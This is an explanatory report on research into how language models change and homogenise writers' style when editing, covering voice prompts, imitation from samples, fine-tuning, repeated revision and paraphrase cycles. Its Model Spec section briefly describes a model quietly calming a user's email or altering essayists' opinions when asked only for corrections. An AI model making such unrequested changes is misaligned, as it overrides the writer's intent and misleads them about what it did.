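Van Nuenen also measured five features of how narrators tell their stories, and these don't fit the explanation well either. The models normally cut clauses about actions and perceptions, with verbs such as "walk" or "hear" (d = −0.31), and the voice instruction almost eliminated this loss (−0.01). They normally add phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" (d = 0.49), and with the instruction they still added quite a lot (0.33). So here the instruction did much more to prevent a removal than to limit an addition. Of the other three features,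 the models nearly stopped adding abstract nouns (from 0.58 to 0.14), but they went on removing words like "because" (from −0.47 to −0.39) and phrases like "I walked" (from −0.29 to −0.20).

Another possibility is that models protect the habits people most readily associate with voice. Contractions are an obvious sign of a chatty writer, and the prompt mentions emotional tone, which may be why it worked so well on emotion words. Few people associate voice with how often a writer uses "the" or "of". This is a guess, though, and pronouns count against it, because "I" and "my" are fairly obvious signs of voice too.

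### Why the stories still became more alike

The next table shows how much closer the stories moved to the centre of their group, measured as Cohen's d. A higher number means more convergence.

| Model | Generic | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The voice instruction didn't noticeably reduce convergence with any of the models. With 300 stories, each of these effect sizes has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so Gemini's small rise could easily be chance, but Claude's is probably real. Under the generic prompt, Claude's rewrites were on average 9% closer to their centre than the originals were to theirs, and under the voice prompt they were 16% closer. The number of features with reduced variance rose from 45 to 55 out of 58, and the median reduction rose from 26% to 34%.

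Even without the voice instruction, the size of the shift predicted convergence poorly. Gemini's average shift under the generic prompt was more than twice GPT-5.4's, but both models had the same effect on spread.

It may seem odd that a model could move texts less and still make them more alike. But the shift figures describe how far the average moved, and the average can stay nearly still while the writers on either side close in on it. Under the rule x(t+1) = m + a(x(t) − m), one pass moves the writers' average by

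(1 − a)(m − x̄)

where x̄ is their average before editing. The gap between any two writers shrinks to a times its original size. The shift therefore depends partly on how far the target m is from the average, but the convergence depends only on a.

Suppose a generic prompt leads a model to move a draft's contraction rate a fifth of the way toward zero, while a request to preserve voice leads it to move the rate halfway toward a more conversational 2 per 100 words. Nora and Felix, who start at 4 and 1 per 100 words, would end up as follows.

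| | Nora | Felix | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Generic (m = 0, a = 0.8) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Voice (m = 2, a = 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Under the voice prompt, the average moves half as far, but the gap between Nora's and Felix's pages closes by 1.5 instead of 0.6. The individual pages also move further, by 0.75 on average instead of 0.5. The overall average doesn't show this because Nora's loss and Felix's gain partly cancel out. Similarly, van Nuenen's finding that contractions barely changed on average doesn't show that individual writers kept their own rates.

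One of the published examples suggests how this could happen with Claude. The narrator sees that a stranger in an online group has changed their username to "disgusting trash", and messages to check that they're okay. In the original, the narrator explains that they like to keep people happy, including strangers. When asked to preserve the voice, Claude adds "Something inside me shifted" and turns one sentence about happiness into three about how quiet and soft the feeling was. The narrator still says "I" and uses contractions, but now sounds like someone writing a literary memoir. If Claude gives many narrators this expressive manner, their stories will become more alike. Van Nuenen chose the examples for their large effects, though, so this one may not be typical.

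Van Nuenen offers a related idea but calls it speculative. The instruction may draw the model's attention to features of the author's voice, which the model then corrects to suit its own preferences.

Under the generic prompt, GPT-5.4 can't have been moving every text towards the same rate of contractions. It removed contractions from the oral histories, which had 3.5 per 100 words, but added them to the Reddit posts, which already had 4.2. It also added some to the more formal written recollections. Van Nuenen takes the changes to the oral histories and recollections as a possible sign that the model moves texts towards a standard register from both directions. That standard may depend on the kind of text, or something else about transcribed speech may explain why the model removed contractions from the oral histories.

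### Weak points of the experiment

Van Nuenen tried only one voice instruction. It adds a request to preserve voice and emotional tone to the generic prompt but drops the request to preserve the story's meaning. That omission may have given Claude more freedom to invent feelings for the narrator. Van Nuenen still asked Claude to improve the story, which is hard to do without changing something, so a request to change as little as possible might have worked much better.

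Length could explain some of the convergence, since counts from longer texts are less noisy. Under the generic prompt, Claude added an average of nine sentences to each story and made the average sentence longer, so its rewrites must have been much longer than the originals. If the voice instruction led Claude to expand the stories further, the extra length may account for some of the rise from 0.36 to 0.65. Van Nuenen doesn't report correcting for length.

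Van Nuenen published matching rates only for the generic prompt (14.3% for GPT-5.4, 1.7% for Claude and 1.0% for Gemini), so we don't know whether the voice instruction made the rewrites easier to trace to their originals. A higher rate for Claude under the voice prompt would mean that its rewrites kept more of what distinguished each story, even as the group became more compact.

Which model seems to preserve the author's voice best depends on the measure. GPT-5.4 changed the 13 markers least, but it changed the stories' perplexity most. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower perplexity means more predictable prose. Van Nuenen measured it with GPT-2, a small, old model. The originals averaged 22.8. Under the generic prompt, Gemini's rewrites averaged 21.8, Claude's 20.7 and GPT-5.4's 17.7.

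The results don't seem to depend much on chance in the models' word choices. When van Nuenen had 50 stories rewritten three separate times, about 83% of the variation in a typical marker came from differences between stories, and the rest from differences between attempts. But all the stories were short, and each rewrite was a single pass. No readers took part either, and van Nuenen acknowledges that it's unclear which changes a reader would notice.

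### Telling the model which edits to make

A writer can also say exactly what the model may change. The closest research is on minimal-edit correction, where a program fixes grammar, spelling and punctuation but otherwise leaves the author's phrasing alone. Researchers have usually trained models specifically for this task, but *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tests whether good instructions are enough, using six commercial models and one whose weights anyone can download.

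The researchers suspect that ordinary prompts lead to overcorrection partly because they state a goal without specifying which edits are allowed. "Preserve the author's voice," for example, leaves it up to the model what counts as voice and whether a longer word or an extra dash would damage it. Nora could instead ask the model to correct errors and leave every correct word, contraction and sentence break as it is. She could then easily check whether it had done so.

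To save time and money, they also put several inputs into one request, and were surprised that the corrections improved. Their tests measured the accuracy of corrections rather than style, but an edit that keeps the author's phrasing is unlikely to change how a page sounds. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study of student essays, asking the model to fix only grammar also changed the text much less than asking it to rewrite at the same length, provided the model didn't see an expert's comments on the argument.

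Strict limits don't help someone who wants more than corrections. Shan and colleagues tested editing prompts such as "Make this sound more formal and school-like" and "Edit this to be punchier and more direct". Someone who asks for this wants their style to change and may not mind losing some of their usual habits.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that writing tools instead suggest about a sentence at a time and have the writer accept each suggestion separately. In its experiment, writers used about 28–30% of the text the AI offered. The judged quality of their writing held steady, and their sense of owning the text fell but didn't disappear. The researchers warn that short suggestions may not be enough for people who want a lot of help, and that long documents would need many requests.

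Writers can feel that a text is their own even if its style isn't recognizably theirs. The writers in Padmakumar and He's study also chose among short suggestions and could refuse them all, yet their essays became more alike when the suggestions came from InstructGPT. Small suggestions leave the sentences Nora typed herself unchanged, but she and Felix can still accept similar suggestions.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

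If developers made restraint the default, writers wouldn't have to ask for it. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a new version organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI regards faithfulness as the foundation, meaning that a model should grasp what people want rather than follow their words literally.

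That could justify either light or heavy editing, depending on what the model takes the writer to want. But according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The passage gives the example of an angry email that a user might later regret sending. The model can point out that risk and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

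The same reasoning seems to rule out making the email calmer without saying so when the user asked only for a grammar check. It would also count against GPT-5-mini's edits to the essays on self-driving cars, because some edits changed the opinions the writers had expressed. It gives less guidance on style. Someone who asks for an "improved" story has asked for some changes, and a model could reasonably include longer words and fewer contractions.

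Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. With either approach, a model still has to judge how much editing a vague request calls for.

The models also may not follow these principles yet. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and van Nuenen tested GPT-5.4 seven months before the Spec came out.

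The new Spec also has guidance on using context such as past chats and memories. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to information about the user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request. In principle, this could help a model learn how Nora writes, but her messages to a chatbot may not sound much like her essays, so she might do better to supply samples of her essays.

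### Giving the model samples of the writer's prose

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models imitate ordinary people's writing from samples. They used news articles, emails, blogs and Reddit posts by 400 writers. For each test, they had GPT-4.1 summarize one of a person's texts. They then gave another model the summary and five other texts by that person, and asked it to write the summarized content in the person's style. For comparison, they also had models write from the summary alone.

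They trained classifiers on genuine texts by all the writers in each collection and counted how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right writer. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

| Kind of text | Chance | Person's real texts | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles (50 writers) | 10% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
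| Emails (150 writers) | 3% | 80% | 29% | 60% |
| Blogs (100 writers) | 5% | 96% | 20% | 44% |
| Reddit posts (100 writers) | 5% | 90% | 19% | 36% |

The samples closed about 60% of the gap between an email written from the summary alone and a real one, but only a third of the gap for blogs and a quarter for Reddit posts, where people's styles vary more.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate personal style in structured formats such as news and email. That conclusion seems too generous for news. The classifiers named the right journalist 88% of the time even when Gemini had seen none of the journalist's writing, presumably because journalists cover different subjects and the summary reveals the subject.

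A second test checked whether an imitation and the original text seemed to be by the same person. It has the same problem, because the two texts always share their content, so a high score is weak evidence that they share a style. For emails, Gemini's imitations passed 96% of the time with samples and 86% without.

The models did about as well with two samples as with ten. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations worse. Across three models, the share of Reddit imitations that the classifiers attributed to the right person fell from 35% to 17%. Wang and colleagues think samples on a single subject show the model less of the person's stylistic range. If so, Nora should supply samples on several subjects rather than five more pages about sailing.

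In the condition closest to editing, the models also received up to the first 50 words of the real text. An AI detector then classified 22% of the Reddit imitations as human, up from 11%, but the classifiers' predictions included the right person 37% of the time, barely more than before. An editor, by contrast, would have the whole draft and could keep most of its sentences.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) also found that samples have limited effects. It tested several ways of prompting a model to imitate particular people. Both traditional and neural methods of checking authorship could still distinguish the imitations from those people's own writing. Zeng and Nini conclude that a few samples don't enable a model to reproduce the stable habits these methods rely on.

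Gupta and Ishihara, whose most successful model imitated writers largely by copying, also looked at which writers were easiest to imitate. Across the models, the consistency of a person's samples mattered most. A distinctive style didn't reliably make a writer easier or harder to imitate. Most of the models' imitations also fell in regions of the style embedding largely separate from the original writers' work.

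More elaborate methods may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks using openly available models fooled authorship checks up to 78% of the time. Those attacks were meant to deceive, and someone who wants an email tidied is unlikely to go to so much trouble.

Imitations can also move closer to their individual targets without becoming more varied as a group. Sawant's imitations kept some trace of each blogger, but they were far more alike than the bloggers' own posts. Similar experiments on edited drafts would also have to compare different writers' pages to measure whether writing samples keep Nora's distinct from Felix's.

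### Training a model on one author

Fine-tuning goes further than supplying samples because it changes the model itself, training it on the author's work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared it with prompting in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers with master's-level training in creative writing for passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted the same task from instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

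Readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Some readers were the trained writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 were college-educated members of the public.

| How often readers chose the AI passage as closer in style | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
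| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers | about 51% | 80% |

The study reports these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For trained writers judging the fine-tuned model, the odds ratio is 8.16, but that doesn't mean they chose the AI eight times as often as the human. The ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. At 74%, these are 0.74/0.26 = 2.85 and 0.26/0.74 = 0.35, and 2.85 is about eight times 0.35. (The percentages for prompting in the table come from working backwards from the odds ratios, 0.16 and 1.06.)

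Fine-tuning also removed much of what identifies a model's prose. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers disliked detectable passages partly because they were dense with clichés, but afterwards clichés made no significant difference.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal. Expert readers strongly preferred human writing to a prompted model's, but not to a fine-tuned model's. In interviews, many of the writers who had preferred the AI passages argued that the value of writing lies in process and intention.

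These results are much better than those from the studies of prompting, but readers compared the passages with other people's imitations, not with the authors' own prose. A passage could therefore be closer to Margaret Atwood's style than a talented writer's imitation and still not be very close. The readers also judged new passages, not edited drafts.

Few people have enough writing to copy the method exactly. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of text by an author and the quality of the imitation, but all their authors had published books. Imitating the cheapest author cost $25, including $3 to generate text. At their assumed price of $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words), the remaining $22 would cover nearly 900,000 tokens of training, or several novels. It is unclear how well fine-tuning would work with a few dozen of Nora's emails.

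Fine-tuning can give each writer a different target, an advantage that an instruction to preserve voice may lack. If Nora's model is tuned toward 4 contractions per 100 words and Felix's toward 1, repeated editing needn't make their writing more alike. This is only a prediction from the rule, because neither of these studies measured how much the authors' models differed from one another.

A model that has learned a writer's usual style might also make that person's writing less varied. If Nora writes a formal condolence letter without contractions, the model might add some because she usually uses them.

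## One text revised many times by a model

In the editing experiments described so far, the model revised each draft once. Two other experiments repeatedly fed models their own output, and the changes tapered off in only one of them. A model refining scientific abstracts made most of its changes in the first two or three rounds and then left the text nearly alone. In the other experiment, models paraphrasing sentences kept changing them, but mostly alternated between two versions.

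### How to measure the size of a round

Both experiments use edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, usually counted in characters. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the normalized edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical texts to 1. Changing "We begin with a prologue." to "We start with a prologue." takes five substitutions in a 25-character sentence, so the normalized distance is 0.2.

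A text is an exact fixed point if the model returns it unchanged. This test is strict because a model may keep moving a comma or a hyphen in a text it has otherwise stopped changing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore also count approximate fixed points. A text is an approximate fixed point if, for two rounds in a row, the normalized edit distance is below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3%.

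A page can pass this test while its style is still changing. Suppose Nora's page has 250 words, about 1,400 characters and ten contractions. The model expands five contractions in one round ("didn't" to "did not") and the other five in the next. Each expansion takes about two edits, so each round has a distance of about 0.007 and adds 2% to the word count. The page counts as approximately fixed even though the model has removed every contraction.

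Results also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, so the same input should produce the same output. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely words.

### Fifty abstracts, ten rounds

Wu and colleagues took 50 abstracts from the 2025 edition of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise each one ten times. Each revision was a new request containing the paper's title, the latest version of the abstract and the same instructions. They did this once at temperature 0 and once at the default temperature, then repeated the process at temperature 0 with 15 abstracts from ICML 2020.

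| | 2025, temperature 0 | 2025, default | 2020, temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstracts the model returned unchanged at least once | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Average rounds before an exact fixed point | 2.60 | 4.66 | 3.00 |
| Average rounds before an approximate fixed point | 1.38 | 2.42 | 1.67 |
| Average change in the last round | 0.0003 | 0.0055 | 0.0010 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 92% | 56% | 80% |

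At temperature 0, the average change to the 2025 abstracts fell from 0.0592 in the first round to 0.0003 in the last. For a 1,500-character abstract, that means about 89 edits in the first round and less than one in the last.

In this experiment, an exact fixed point is a text that the model returned unchanged at least once, but the model could still change it in a later round. At the default temperature, GPT-5.5 returned 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged at some point but only 28 in the last round, so it must have started changing at least 19 of them again. Even at temperature 0, it changed four abstracts in the last round that it had left alone earlier. That shouldn't happen if the same input always gives the same output, but the hardware can introduce small variations.

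The model's instructions were to revise only where this would bring a genuine improvement, to keep any sentence that was already optimal, and to avoid needless paraphrasing and synonym swaps. The first-round change of 6% is therefore probably much smaller than you would get from a bare request to improve a text.

In the first round, GPT-5.5 changed the 2020 abstracts more (0.0764) than the 2025 abstracts. One possible reason is that some authors in 2025 had already polished their abstracts with a model, which left less to change. Fifteen abstracts are too few to tell, and Wu and colleagues say only that scientific writing may have changed over time.

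### The relaxation curve

Wu and colleagues describe this pattern as relaxation, by analogy with a physical system that settles into equilibrium. For the default temperature, they fitted this curve to the average change in each round:

Δ(t) = 0.0585 × exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first round is t = 0. The first term shrinks by about 60% each round, because exp(−0.923) is about 0.40. The second term is a floor, the amount of change that continues no matter how many rounds there are.

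| Round | Decaying part | Floor | Predicted change | Share of all decaying change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0585 | 0.0070 | 0.0655 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.0232 | 0.0070 | 0.0302 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.0092 | 0.0070 | 0.0162 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0037 | 0.0070 | 0.0107 | 4% |

About 60% of the decaying part of the change occurs in the first round. With the floor included, the second round still changes the text nearly half as much as the first.

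The curve explains 99% of the variation in the averages, but a close fit is easier to get when a curve has three adjustable numbers and only ten points to fit. The smooth average also doesn't show that any one abstract settles gradually. It would decay in the same way if GPT-5.5 changed each abstract by the same amount every round until it suddenly stopped, and if each round it stopped changing 60% of those still changing.

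The predicted changes for all ten rounds add up to about 0.17, but the final abstracts may be closer to the drafts than that, because one round can undo another. If one round changes "begin" to "start" and the next changes it back, the two rounds add 0.4 to the total but leave the sentence unchanged. The floor contributes 0.07 over ten rounds, more than the whole first round, and much of that could come from swaps that later rounds reverse.

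Small changes can also build up in one direction. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files for readability five times in a row. Each round changed less than the one before, yet the average file grew from under 60 lines of code to about 73, partly because the model kept splitting functions into smaller ones. Measuring the total change in a text requires comparing each version with the original. Peitek and colleagues compared each version with all the earlier ones, because comparing only consecutive versions would miss when the model reversed an earlier change.

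### Why the first pass does the most

Peitek and colleagues found a decline similar to the one in the abstracts. GPT-5.1 left 45% of lines of code unchanged in the first round, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four. It changed 55% of lines in the first round and 24% in the second, so the second round changed 44% as many as the first. The corresponding figure from the curve for abstracts is 46%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because change was measured in lines of code in one study and in edits to prose in the other.

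An obvious explanation is that the model edits a human's text on the first pass and its own text on later passes. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) describes AI detectors that rely on this difference. They have a model rewrite a text, measure the edit distance, and treat a small change as a sign that a model wrote the text. The threshold varies with the kind of text, which makes these detectors hard to use on unfamiliar material.

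*ARB* (2026), a collection for testing detectors, reports a normalized edit distance of 0.602 for rewrites of human texts and 0.348 for rewrites of texts that a model had written from scratch. These distances count tokens (words or parts of words), so they aren't comparable with Wu and colleagues' figures. The difference only approximates a comparison of first and second passes, because the model-written texts never had a human draft.

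*Learn-to-Distance* (2026) treats a model's rewrite as a projection of the human text onto the region of texts that the model tends to write. Projecting the result again would change nothing. Models choose words partly at random, so later rewrites would still differ a little, but by about the same amount each time. GPT-5.5's changes instead shrank from 0.030 in the second round to 0.016 in the third and 0.011 in the fourth, so it seems to have taken several rounds to bring the text to where one projection would have put it. The instruction to edit sparingly may have slowed it down.

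### Whether the last version is better

For ten of the abstracts revised at temperature 0, Wu and colleagues asked another model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision. It chose the tenth revision every time. The table gives its average scores out of 5.

| | Original | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
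| Conciseness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Scientific style | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Technical fidelity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Unnecessary change | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

This is weak evidence that repeated refinement improves a text, because the test used only ten abstracts and one judge, and no people took part. The final scores are also suspiciously high. GPT-5.5 usually stopped after two or three rounds, so the tenth version was often much the same as the third, yet the conciseness score rose from 4.2 to a perfect score on every abstract. The judge, Gemini, may favor the kind of writing GPT-5.5 produces, and comparing three versions side by side can exaggerate small differences between them.

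Gemini's scores also didn't measure whether the abstracts still sounded like their authors. A higher score for scientific style could even mean that an abstract had lost some individuality, though few readers look for individuality in a conference abstract.

### Fifteen rounds of paraphrase

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that tested imitations of ordinary people's writing, studied repeated paraphrasing in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 human-written English sentences from sources such as restaurant reviews, news and stories, and had eight models from 2024 paraphrase each sentence 15 times in succession.

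When a model revised a sentence repeatedly, each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier rather than moving further and further from the original, even though there are many ways to say the same thing. In one original sentence, the filibuster stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o-mini's version had "dominating the minority" in round 7, "overpowering the minority" in round 8, and "dominating the minority" again in round 9.

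In a longer example, a writer praises Australia's tradition of "an honest days pay for an honest days work" and its "spectacular landscapes". Through round 7, the published odd-numbered versions have "fair compensation" and "stunning" landscapes, and the even-numbered ones have "fair pay" and "breathtaking" landscapes. The writer's phrases disappear in the first round and don't return, except for "fair go", which the writer had put in quotation marks.

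The text keeps drifting even while these phrases alternate. The author calls Australia the best country in the world, and the first two paraphrases keep that claim. From round 3 on, Australia becomes only one of the finest, most exceptional or most remarkable places. A reader who compared only rounds 6 and 7 would see a few swapped adjectives and miss this earlier change in the claim.

To measure the cycle, Wang and colleagues compare each version with the one two rounds before it:

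τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the normalized edit distance. With 15 rounds there are 13 comparisons. If the text alternates perfectly between two versions, every distance is 0 and τ = 1. Llama 3 70B, whose cycle was relatively weak, scored 0.60, while Mistral 7B scored 0.71, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Wang and colleagues put the edit distance of a direct paraphrase at 0.68, so versions two rounds apart were much closer than a text and its paraphrase usually are.

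A high τ shows that versions two rounds apart are alike, but a text that never changes also scores 1. To distinguish such a text from one that alternates between two forms, you also need the distance between neighboring versions. Wang and colleagues plotted the distances between all pairs of rounds as a grid. For paraphrasing, the grid shows a checkerboard pattern because the odd rounds are close to one another, as are the even rounds.

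They also measured how predictable each version was from the one before it and from the one after it. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable, soon became low in the forward direction. In the backward direction, it started high and then fell to about the same level. It's easy to get from a later paraphrase back to the one before it, but hard to get from the first paraphrase back to the human sentence, which usually lies outside the cycle.

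### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to disrupt the two-step pattern, testing mostly paragraphs. Each round, they randomly picked one of four prompts, which asked the model to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text. In other tests, they switched among four models from three companies or raised the temperature from 0.6 to as high as 1.5. The pattern persisted each time, although higher temperatures made the versions differ more, and still higher ones produced nonsense.

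If the cycle continues when several models take turns revising a text, they probably tend to produce similar wordings. Nora might not escape the cycle by having one chatbot revise another's work.

Other changes did weaken the cycle. A long prompt calling for varied vocabulary and sentence structures lowered GPT-4o-mini's τ from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. This suggests that the model mostly exchanges synonyms after the first round, so a few more make little difference.

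The way the main experiment selected revisions probably strengthened the cycles. The model produced ten candidates each round, and the most likely one went on to the next. A chatbot normally gives its user one answer, chosen partly at random. When Wang and colleagues instead picked one of the candidates at random, the cycles weakened.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) used one answer per round and found much less repetition. They took the opening sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news articles and had four models rephrase each sentence 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely word, most sentences soon stopped changing or settled into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B switched between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" throughout the published example. Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that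 "commences" and a narrative that "begins", and never returned to "We".

With some randomness, the models kept producing new versions. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences over 50 rounds, depending on the source. When Geng and colleagues extended this to 500 rounds, 66% to 76% of the sequences still included new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred exactly within 50 rounds, though their individual sentences often did.

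These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' if the models were producing slight variations on a few recurring wordings. Geng and colleagues counted two sentences as different if they differed by a comma, whereas τ takes near matches into account. But "stable cycle" overstates what an ordinary user would see, which is more like repeated returns to similar wordings.

### Why refinement settles and paraphrase alternates

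The most likely explanation is that the requests differed. A model asked to paraphrase a sentence has failed if it returns the sentence unchanged, but a model asked to improve it may leave it alone because it is already good enough. If a model has to change something every time but tends to use only a few wordings, it will often return to the wording it has just replaced. This is an inference, because the two main experiments also differ in the models, the kinds of text and the way they chose each round's output.

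One of Wang and colleagues' tests supports the idea that the model returns to the nearest wording that the request doesn't rule out. They showed the model the previous version as well as the current one, and asked for a paraphrase that differed from both. The texts then began to repeat every three rounds instead of every two. If the request rules nothing out, the model can return the same text.

Peitek and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the request, since they gave one model the same files with different instructions. When the prompt was for better readability in general, the code settled. When the prompt included "especially with respect to identifier naming", GPT-5.1 was still renaming things in about 20% of lines in later rounds, even in files that had good names originally. A prompt that emphasized comments led to many changes to comments in the first round and few after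 that. So a request to improve something can also keep a model making changes indefinitely, perhaps when there are many equally good options and no obvious stopping point. Synonyms in prose may be like names in code in this respect.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) shows the effect of the instruction in a more extreme case. A small model rewrote one sentence about music 50 times. When the prompt asked for a slightly more natural sentence with the same meaning, each version stayed close in meaning to the last (a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95), and similarity to the original leveled off at about 0.75. When the prompt asked the model to negate the main idea, the text never stabilized. One starting sentence is weak evidence, though, and repeated negation would be expected to keep changing a text.

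Repeated changes can also lead back to earlier versions when the task allows many alternatives. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) told models to alter a small computer program 300 times, with no requirement that it work better or keep doing the same thing. In 87% of the sequences, more than 93% of the alterations led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional program that made random alterations didn't converge in a comparable way. Wang and colleagues have no such baseline, so we don't know whether a person who had to paraphrase a sentence 15 times would also start alternating, though most people probably would by the tenth round.

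Wang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the cycle appears in any task that can be undone. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B, so the model can always return to the earlier text. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini repeat four other tasks on paragraphs and found τ of 0.87 for translation, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplification and 0.65 for changes between formal and informal style. The translation and formality results are weak evidence because the instructions for those tasks switched direction every round, which built in a return after two rounds.

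The polishing result complicates the contrast between refinement and paraphrase. After about seven rounds, polished texts two rounds apart were nearly the same. The score of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o-mini had almost stopped changing the text, but Wang and colleagues report that it alternated in this task too. Their prompt was only "Please polish the following text", which didn't give the model permission to leave good sentences alone. GPT-5.5 had that permission, but it is also a much stronger model. Running GPT-5.5 on the same abstracts with each prompt would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

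Real requests for another pass may differ from both experiments. Wu and colleagues started a new chat each time, so the input didn't show that the model had written the text. If Nora types "again" in the same chat, the input includes the model's last version and suggests that she is dissatisfied with it. The model may well treat that as a demand for change.

### Settling down is not the same as becoming alike

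A text can stop changing under repeated revision without becoming more like other texts. Suppose Nora's page starts with 4 contractions per 100 words and Felix's with 1, and each round moves each page 60% of the remaining way to its own target, which is 3 for Nora and 0 for Felix. The changes shrink from 0.6 to 0.24 to about 0.1, much like the decaying part of Wu and colleagues' curve. Both pages soon settle, still 3 contractions per 100 words apart. If they shared a target, the changes would shrink at the same rate, but the gap would close.

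Wu and colleagues write that repeated revision leads to a "model-preferred" region, but they measured distances only between versions of the same abstract, so their results don't show whether the 50 abstracts became more like one another. Alternation between versions of a text doesn't show whether different texts are converging either. The sentence about the filibuster kept changing, but "steamrolling" never came back, so continued change doesn't mean that a writer's voice has survived.

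Most studies that measure style in human drafts cover only one round of editing, and the experiments with many rounds count edits, repeated sentences or changes in meaning. No study from 2026 appears to have measured how much the styles of different writers' drafts vary after each round.

Wu and colleagues' abstracts would be enough for a first test. There are 11 versions of each, so a researcher could measure how similar the abstracts are to one another after every round, comparing function words or style embeddings on a scale fixed by the originals. Personal essays would be a better test, because abstracts are usually written by several people and in a format that leaves little room for individual style.

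## Whether different texts end up alike after many rounds

Suppose a friend reads only the latest version of a page that has been rewritten many times, and has to guess from its style whether Nora or Felix wrote the original draft. If the friend can do no better than chance, the starting text has stopped mattering. Researchers study this with transmission chains of models, in which each model receives only the previous model's version, as in the game of telephone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* explains that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method to study human memory.

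Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 rounds each. They started from 20 human texts (news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments) and used six models, most of them small or now outdated. In some chains the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In others it had to write an original text inspired by the one it received, or to continue it. The researchers ran each combination five times and tracked four properties:

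- toxicity, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful;
- positivity, a score from −1 to 1 based on a list of positive and negative words;
- difficulty, which depends on sentence length and the share of long words;
- length in characters.

One starting text is an angry message ending a friendship with someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. The writer calls this person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased the message 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship but now complained of "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The chain in which each text took inspiration from the previous one ended with a paragraph praising authentic relationships, and the chain in which each text continued the previous one ended with a eulogy for a dear friend.

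### Estimating an attractor

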